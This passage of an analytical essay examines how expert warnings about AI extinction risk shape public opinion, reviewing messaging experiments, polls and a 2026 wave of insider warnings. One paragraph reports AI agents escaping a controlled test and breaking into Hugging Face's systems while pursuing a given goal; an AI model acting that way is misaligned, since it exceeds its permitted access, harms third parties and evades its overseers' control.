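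He also thought concern alone might not be enough. Governments might find good measures too hard to carry out quickly. Someone who understood the danger might also see the benefits, such as much longer lives, and accept the risk. And countries that all wanted to slow down might not trust one another to do it. The events of 2023 support his view to some extent, since the heads of three leading companies signed a statement about extinction and went on competing.

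Soares thinks experts have been too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025), he argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if an expert sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they will treat the belief as shameful. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest comment was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this might begin within three years.

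This looks like a small case of pluralistic ignorance, though it is one anecdote from someone with a book to promote. As further evidence, Soares cites the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they wrote to replied, most people in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The private praise suggests that blunt speech can persuade people without making them willing to speak openly themselves.

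Soares's main dispute is over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that it was about extinction and to give it stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that a milder bill might have become law. Soares thought Cruz and Vance had mistaken AI regulation for ordinary interference in a young industry because its supporters had hidden their real reason. He asks why people who believed that everyone might die would propose annual reports.

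Soares admits that the veto fits both views. A critic asked who would have switched sides for a stronger bill, given that AI companies and investors were already lobbying against the weak one. Soares replied that he had probably expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to do more for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. His case is therefore stronger for speeches than for bills, because a speech can succeed by changing what people talk about, but a bill also needs votes.

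### People inside the companies

The experts who know most about advanced AI often work for the companies that build it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish and post. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering.

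In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) ask these employees to speak anyway. They argue that many employees privately think the race to build superhuman AI is reckless and would prefer a ban, but join a company in the hope of making it a little safer. In their view, employees can keep their jobs but should say publicly that they would support an agreement to stop, because without such statements there can be no common knowledge that people want one. Bagiński and Buteau also ask others to praise employees who speak out and to be suspicious of those who don't.

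Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He doubted that a ban was politically possible and thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy the managers he hoped to influence. Hinton was already saying such things, and Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees were willing to join in. Even if half the safety staff spoke out, the other half would disagree, and outsiders would see a divided profession. He preferred to argue the case internally.

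Soares answered that even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He also thought that safety researchers who gave cheerful interviews about their work led listeners to think scientists had the situation under control. In the earlier British case, officials similarly called beef safe without stating the conditions its safety depended on.

Several employees took up the invitation in replies to the essay. One who worked on improving models at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, and said he would probably quit if he thought large numbers of people at other companies felt as he did. This is a threshold in Granovetter's sense, but he could not tell whether it had been reached while the others stayed quiet. Another researcher remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, although in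 hindsight there had often been nothing definite to fear. The replies show that some of the silence came from caution rather than a lack of concern, but not how common such views are, because they came from readers of a forum where worry about AI is normal.

The demand that people be suspicious of colleagues who stay silent seems more doubtful. Praising people who speak up makes it easier to be honest. But if people lose their friends' respect by staying silent, some will sign statements they don't believe, and outsiders will no longer be able to tell what the signatures mean. One commenter expected this. Kuran and Sunstein had described the same problem among officials who exaggerated their concern about a waste dump.

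### Alarm before a coalition

By 2026 another objection had appeared. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a small technical community issued its warnings before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. For years its members had preferred private meetings with officials to public campaigns. When they went public, they talked about extinction, which ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

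The next month someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted on the message board of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. One suspect is too little evidence for the article's suggestion that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm without giving people a way to act. The article also notes that decades of frightening climate warnings have not produced the violence one might expect, and many of those who cheered the attack online seemed motivated more by hatred of billionaires than by fear of extinction.

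The argument about numbers is more convincing. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people will march about jobs, surveillance and their children, and that Congress will respond to whichever groups show up. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a coalition built on those issues would drop extinction as soon as it had to choose, and would damage the community's best asset, the credibility of its experts. Both have a point, and whether to build the coalition depends partly on the law campaigners want. People angry about data centres might stop one from opening, but they would have little reason to insist on tests of whether AI models could escape human control.

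Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that the experts had spoken before the danger was close, while Transformer argued that they spoke before they had allies. Waiting would have helped with the first problem, but not necessarily with the second. Before 2023, the experts had few people to recruit because hardly anyone had used a chatbot, and the warnings themselves brought in some of the allies. John Sherman, a video producer who now runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, joined the cause after reading an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in the spring of 2023.

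## Experiments on what AI risk messages do to the public

The 2023 polls could not separate the effect of the experts' warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, because the public met both at about the same time. Researchers have since tried to isolate the effect of the warnings by showing them to some people and not to others. One of the first claims they tested was the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI is already doing.

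### The charge of distraction

Two weeks after Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to set science fiction aside and focus on today's problems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed such problems, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary dangers.

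An editorial in Nature that June also complained that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial said such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thought *Nature*'s editorial close to reckless. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People accept about one serious accident per ten million commercial flights, and he would tolerate no higher chance of human extinction. To dismiss the danger from AI, *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be almost certain that researchers such as Stuart Russell were wrong, and they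 had no comparable expertise behind them.

Price's principle explains why a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but someone can accept it and still believe that warnings about extinction distract from wrongful arrests. Price asks why people can't care about both, and researchers can measure whether they do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how messages about AI risk affect the public in three experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms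 or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed their answers. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, adjusted because the researchers ran many tests.

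| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
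| The same | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more plausible, with a rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of the scale's range. Participants still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. If anything, reading about extinction made some of them slightly more worried about present harms too.

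The exception is the drop in the second experiment, where extinction headlines made present harms seem less serious. The drop just missed statistical significance. It was nearly 5 percent of the scale, about two-thirds as large as the rise in concern about catastrophe, so it would matter if it were real. But it was probably a fluke, because it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one. The results support little more than what Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

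These experiments asked people to rate risks, and a participant can rate every risk highly. News outlets and legislative committees have limited space and time, so attention to one risk can leave less for another. Hanna, Bender and *Nature* objected largely to what regulators were doing and to who dominates the conversation, so the charge could be right about institutions even if it is wrong about the public. Testing this would require counting, for example, news stories and hearings about wrongful arrests before and after the 2023 warnings, and estimating how many there would have been without the warnings.

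According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

### How far an argument moves people

Headlines report that someone is worried but give readers little reason to agree. Katja Grace and Nathan Young wanted to know which reasons the public finds persuasive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four polls of about 570 Americans in all, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

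In the main poll, 65 percent gave the same answer both times, 20 percent gave a higher answer the second time and 15 percent gave a lower one. The average answer rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those shares apply to all 500 participants, about 100 people raised their answers and 75 lowered them, a difference that could be due to chance.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Grace and Young presented AI's potential to contribute a great deal to music production as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated this argument the third most compelling, though it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. People who answer the same question twice in a few minutes often give different answers whatever they read in between, especially with a slider, which is hard to return to exactly the same position.

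Counterarguments had a larger effect. In their first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. They did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed, but they think removing the counterarguments is the likely explanation. Newspaper articles that quote an expert's warning about AI usually include a counterargument too.

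The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising because advocates use it constantly. It said that experts assign a substantial probability, for example 5 percent, to human extinction. A reader suggested that it did badly because of the 5 percent figure. Participants' initial estimates in the main poll averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11, so someone who had answered 24 may have learned that experts were less worried than he was.

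If that is right, a sincere warning can reassure an audience that is already more alarmed than the expert. The evidence is thin. The survey spread 500 people over eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one, and AI Impacts calls it "small and scrappy". But the explanation is easy to test by giving some people the number and others only the experts' reasons.

The results of a talk at Harvard look far more dramatic. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for 13 minutes, drawing on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience did so for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly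 permanent, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

Much of that jump comes from the format of the answer sheet. Attendees chose among seven ranges, and the researchers represented each range by its midpoint, so the median could not fall between 50 and 70. Only a few people near the middle had to move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" for the median to jump. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 attendees, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and six went down.

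This is still a bigger shift than AI Impacts found, and chance is unlikely to explain 29 against six. But the audience was unusual: they had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93 percent of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have been easier to persuade than most people, or they may have had less room to move because they started so high. Another forty people filled in the first survey but not the second. If some of them left unimpressed, the matched answers make the talk look more effective than it was.

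The study also had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after an hour-long lecture on something else, so it can't show how much of the change came from being asked again. Attendees heard the argument live from a practised speaker, among other listeners, then immediately answered questions whose preferred answers were obvious. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure to agree, but attendees may still have wanted to. Soares, who spoke, and Kestin, who moderated, were also reporting on their own event.

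People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, but the general pattern makes sense, since an argument has little effect on someone who has already heard it.

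The two studies handled counterarguments differently. Kestin raised several, including the idea that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing, but Soares could reply immediately, and estimates still rose. The AI Impacts poll presented counterarguments without replies, and a reader of the post suggested adding a response to each in future. A warning might stay more persuasive after an objection if the expert is there to answer it, but nobody has compared the same objections with and without a reply.

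The amount people read may also matter. Bingaman and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some people a single sentence warning that AI could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55 percent in that group and 58 percent among people who saw no message. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans more to read, with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI, and found that their views shifted substantially within one session.

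That group was only a check that reading could change anyone's mind in so short a time. The main experiment, with another 718 people, tested whether it matters if a writer says that a language model "thinks" and "decides". This wording made little or no difference. Experts often argue about such words, but readers seem to respond much more to being told that there is a danger.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

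Convincing people that a danger is greater does not make them write to a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is a poor subject for getting the public to act. They say that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 with news stories about young people who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

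In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This kept them from rating every message highly, as they could have on a rating scale. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall.

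According to the paper's abstract, extinction ranked last in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

Forced choices have their own weakness because they measure each message's strength only relative to the others. Even the top-ranked message may persuade nobody to do anything, while the last may still persuade people. The researchers' own focus groups point to this problem, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

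Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one odd message about an AI therapist. A better-written warning about extinction might have scored higher too.

The explanation, that people recoil from reminders of death, is less certain than the ranking. If it were right, people should also recoil from messages about weapons of mass destruction, but these did better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which frightened Americans about nuclear war and, by their account, affected policy. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but if extinction messages do worse because extinction is unfamiliar, the fear of death is hardly needed to explain the result.

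All four authors work for organisations with an interest in the result. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They had an incentive to find that professional campaigning on everyday subjects works. But they don't seem hostile to the extinction argument, since they take the risk seriously and say the argument moved them to act.

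Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reached a similar conclusion about extinction with a stronger design. In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. But jobs scored only 58. Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested environmental harms, so they could not compare their top-ranked topic with the one that scored highest here. Britons and Americans may also respond differently.

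Concrete messages therefore seem to be a good way to fill a meeting. That doesn't settle what an expert should say, because changing the subject also changes the remedy people ask for. An expert who thinks extinction is the main danger would make AI risk more salient if she switched to a more concrete subject, but she would lose the framing she cares about.

### What the expert adds

In all these experiments people read about a danger, and it is hard to tell whether an expert's name made any difference. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. But people can trust one source more than another and still respond to both in the same way.

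In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some received a short text on how AI helps or harms the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet, and the others received no text. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
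|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the text from positive to negative shifted people's responses by about 50 points, while changing the messenger shifted them by at most two. The negative text was only about energy, but it also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. The messenger significantly affected only one of the many outcomes, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge.

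This experiment doesn't show that expertise is unimportant, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings and no participants read the claim without scientific authority behind it. Readers can also picture electricity use, and outsiders can check claims about it. When the claim is that a future machine may kill everyone, people may have little to go on except who is saying it. Grace's suggestion that Stephen Hawking's worry worked like a fire alarm depends on people relying on the speaker in this way, and an experiment on energy use can't test it.

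Research on other risks comes closer to measuring the effect experts have as a group. The best-studied case is agreement among climate scientists. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of how many scientists agreed rose by about 13 percentage points, and the researchers argued that this led to small increases in belief, worry and support for action.

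In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the same one-sentence message on 10,527 people. It made people's beliefs about what scientists think more accurate by about half a standard deviation. It raised worry by only a twentieth of a standard deviation and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that most scientists also consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

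So a statement of consensus can tell people what experts believe while barely changing their own feelings. It is still useful for creating common knowledge, which was one aim of the 2023 extinction statement. But people who worry about AI have no figure to quote like the 97 percent consensus among climate scientists. They have a survey in which researchers' median risk estimate was about 5 percent. That result shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, though newspaper readers may find it reassuring.

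Experts on AI also disagree in public, and experiments on other risks suggest that such disagreement has mixed effects. Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, found that people given two conflicting estimates of a pollution risk put too much weight on the higher one. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental measures.

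The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how dangerous people think something is and the other concerns what they want done about it. Together they suggest that in a debate like the one over AI, disagreement among experts could keep people worried while weakening their support for any particular remedy. However, the pollution result may not apply to AI, because the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll did lower people's estimates.

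Proposing a remedy can also affect how dangerous people think something is. In the early 2000s, health authorities in several countries recommended precautions against the weak electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts, although they had no firm evidence of harm. Many officials expected this to calm people. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reports an experiment in which only some participants learned of such precautions. Those who did tended to see the fields as more dangerous and to have less trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

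In *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings*, Wiedemann and colleagues (2013) repeated the test in nine countries. The effect was weaker and appeared only in some countries and with some kinds of precaution. But the researchers found no support for the officials' hope that precautions reassure people.

This reaction is reasonable. If the toxicologist advises a town to fit filters, residents can infer that she thinks the solvent is worth filtering out. That is a problem for an official who wants to take a precaution and keep people calm, as British ministers wanted to do with beef, but less of a problem for an expert who is trying to warn people, since her proposal may help to warn them.

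### One reading and months of news

Participants in these studies read what the researchers gave them and answered questions within the hour. Hou and colleagues also discarded the answers of anyone who failed a comprehension test. Outside a survey, many people would skip the article, and those who read it would see other articles, talk to friends and forget much of it. In this respect, the surveys probably exaggerate the effect of a single warning. Few of the experiments looked for effects a week later.

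A one-session experiment may also understate the effect of a long series of messages. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to detect in one sitting could build up over repeated reading. The effect could equally level off, since readers may learn nothing from the tenth article that they didn't learn from the first. In YouGov's 2023 figures, concern about AI ending the human race was slightly lower in November than in April, which gives no sign of a build-up.

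The control groups had lived through those months too. Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered in 2024, and many of those who read no headlines in the experiment must have read some the year before. The experiments therefore compared people who had probably heard the warning already with people who had just heard it again. They are a poor guide to what the first warnings did, but a fairly good guide to what an expert's comment does once a risk is already in the news.

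Surveys of this kind cannot measure salience well, because a questionnaire about AI makes everyone think about the subject, including the control group. King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided this problem in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* by working with 48 American news outlets, most of them small. Several outlets at a time ran stories on a broad subject such as immigration or jobs, in whichever of two weeks the researchers had chosen at random. Over the following week, people wrote extra social media posts on the subject equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's total.

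A handful of small outlets produced that effect, so coverage of a famous scientist's warning by every major newspaper could presumably have a much larger one. The same method could test the part of the distraction charge that remains untested. If outlets planning to report an expert's warning about AI chose the week at random, researchers could compare how many stories about wrongful arrests they ran in weeks with and without the warning.

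## The AI warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By 16 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of advanced AI, and pollsters were asking Americans whether AI would destroy humanity. But many Americans had already been worried about AI for months, and some of the politicians who cited Coxon had made their proposals before he spoke.

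### A worried public with other priorities

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

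That leaves only about 2 percent who did both, which suggests that roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue did not think extinction was likely and had other reasons for naming it. This is a rough estimate because the percentages are small and rounded.

Gallup (2026) measures salience more strictly, by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. From January to July 2026, the share who named advancing computers or technology never exceeded 1 percent, and in six of the seven months it was below half a percent. Some people who answered "unemployment" may have had AI in mind, but only 1 to 3 percent gave that answer.

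Other measures also showed high and rising concern. A Quinnipiac University poll in mid-March found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that this was up 11 points in a year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a similar rise in a Bentley University and Gallup survey, from 31 percent to nearly four in ten. In May, 71 percent of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

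Two events in July gave people more to worry about. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newsletter Big Technology describes hundreds of agents working together to exploit the site's security gaps as they pursued a goal they had been given in the test. Reuters reported that neither company knew about the break-in at first.

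On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A year earlier, the safety researcher Neel Nanda had doubted that even 50 of the companies' employees would publicly support a ban. The letter asked for much less than a ban, so it did not prove him wrong. But employees who wondered whether colleagues shared their unease could now see how many had signed.

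### A resignation and a reply

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints most of the post. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2031, and that executives and senior researchers who spoke carefully to the press expressed fear in private. He thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

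He said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse the companies of faking that work. He also said he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's methods for making AI safe, answered within a day. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that he worried instead about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

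On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said it had literally been his job to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Jason Wolfe, who still worked at OpenAI, called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

Reporters strengthened some parts of Hubinger's message and dropped others, much as Kasperson and colleagues would have predicted. Hubinger had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Stanciuc's article said flatly that the company was not on a path to finding a plan, and it called Hubinger, a team leader, a "serving executive". In its account of a poll later that month, Reuters gave the 10 percent figure but left out his remark that present models posed little risk. Readers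 could easily have thought he was describing the chatbots they already used.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a post in favour of a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI but not the letter asking for a pause, whereas now they supported a remedy, though a vague one.

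### Why this post travelled

Hinton, one of the most eminent people in the field, had resigned from Google in 2023 to say much the same thing. The science writer Philip Ball points out in Prospect magazine that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were not new, and asks why a junior researcher's post had such an impact. Nobody has measured whether the post reached more people than the warnings of 2023. But the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown within days of it, which did not happen after Hinton's resignation.

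Ball suggests it was the last straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives, which fits the polls from the spring and summer. In Granovetter's terms, a small push can have a large effect when many people are close to their thresholds, even if the person who gives it isn't important.

Coxon's junior position may also have mattered less than it seems, because much of his post reported what his colleagues believed, and he did not have to be an authority on extinction to do that. Others could easily confirm such a claim, and Hubinger did so almost immediately, writing "we really do earnestly believe" it. Hinton could vouch for the argument, but he had been outside the companies for three years and could not speak for their current staff.

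Hubinger's reply was harder to dismiss than the resignation because he was still drawing a salary from the company he was describing. People who quit have a decision to justify, and Big Technology notes that speaking out against AI companies can be a good career, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. Hubinger had also given a number, which is easier to put in a headline than a paragraph of reasoning.

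The Hugging Face attack probably helped as well. In 2023 worried experts had to ask people to imagine an AI system escaping its makers' control, but by September 2026 they could point to an example. Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like this one had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down. Congressional elections were also two months away, so politicians were looking for issues to talk about.

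A single episode can't show which of these mattered most. The better candidates are the attack, the staff letter and a serving employee's public agreement, because these were new and an insider's resignation was not. They also make it likely that somebody else would have set off a similar debate if Coxon had left quietly. Several researchers, some of whom had already quit, were ready to support him within hours. His post probably had more effect on why the debate came in the second week of September than on whether it happened at all.

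Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the new warnings gave dates, which makes them easier to check but also easier to misremember. If Hubinger is right that the risk is just over 10 percent, humanity has nearly a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade. Someone who at first thinks Hubinger and a colleague who puts the risk at zero are equally likely to be right should, after ten years without a catastrophe, still see about a 47 percent chance that Hubinger was right. But if nothing has happened by January 2031, people who remember only that experts expected AI to "kill us all by the end of the decade" may dismiss the warnings as a false alarm. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared the same about the earlier warnings.

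### What the polls detected

Several organisations polled Americans in the following weeks. Their results on extinction differ widely because they asked different questions. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First did for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a second poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a third, done for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

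| Poll | When | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (voters) | 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | The risk is significant, or it is almost certain to happen | 37% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
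| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Very concerned about this | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Someone who thinks there is a small but real chance of extinction could tell Quinnipiac they are "somewhat concerned" and tell ABC they do not see a "high risk." Comparing the 27 percent from June with the 73 percent from September therefore does not show that the warnings nearly tripled the number of frightened people. The stricter questions gave 33 to 38 percent after the warnings, which might mean a modest rise since June. But The Argument asked only registered voters and used different wording, so there might equally have been no rise.

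The figures also look similar to those of 2023. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that 61 percent thought AI could threaten civilisation, close to Politico's 63 percent.

In the Politico poll, 17 percent of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Hubinger's much lower figure could have reassured them, which may have offset some of the alarm it caused in other people. A reader of the AI Impacts survey suspected that the survey's 5 percent figure could reassure people in the same way.

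Poll questions repeated in the same words are better evidence. Reuters/Ipsos had been asking since March whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent said negative in the four days ending 20 September, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share so far.

That poll had 1,277 respondents, so the standard error of a share near 39 percent is about 1.4 percentage points. If the August sample was about as large, its standard error was about 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.4² + 1.3²), or about 1.9 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of just under four points. Chance alone could therefore produce a rise of three points. The true change could have been anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven.

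On a question that Quinnipiac repeated, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell instead, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent at the end of September. Chance could also explain this difference. If the September sample was about as large as the one in March, the true share is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points. Opinion might have improved over the summer and then worsened after the warnings, although the Bentley–Gallup figures show no sign of a summer improvement.

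Together, the answers to the two questions make a sudden jump in general pessimism about AI unlikely. They don't rule out a change in beliefs about extinction, because neither question mentions it. A person could become more afraid of superintelligence in 2035 while feeling the same as before about the AI in her email. Yet the Quinnipiac figure had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, without any warning as famous as Coxon's.

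The warnings did reach people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience. Either most of them had already made up their minds about AI, or they heard the warning and did not connect it with what pollsters asked about.

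### Attention and the shape of the worry

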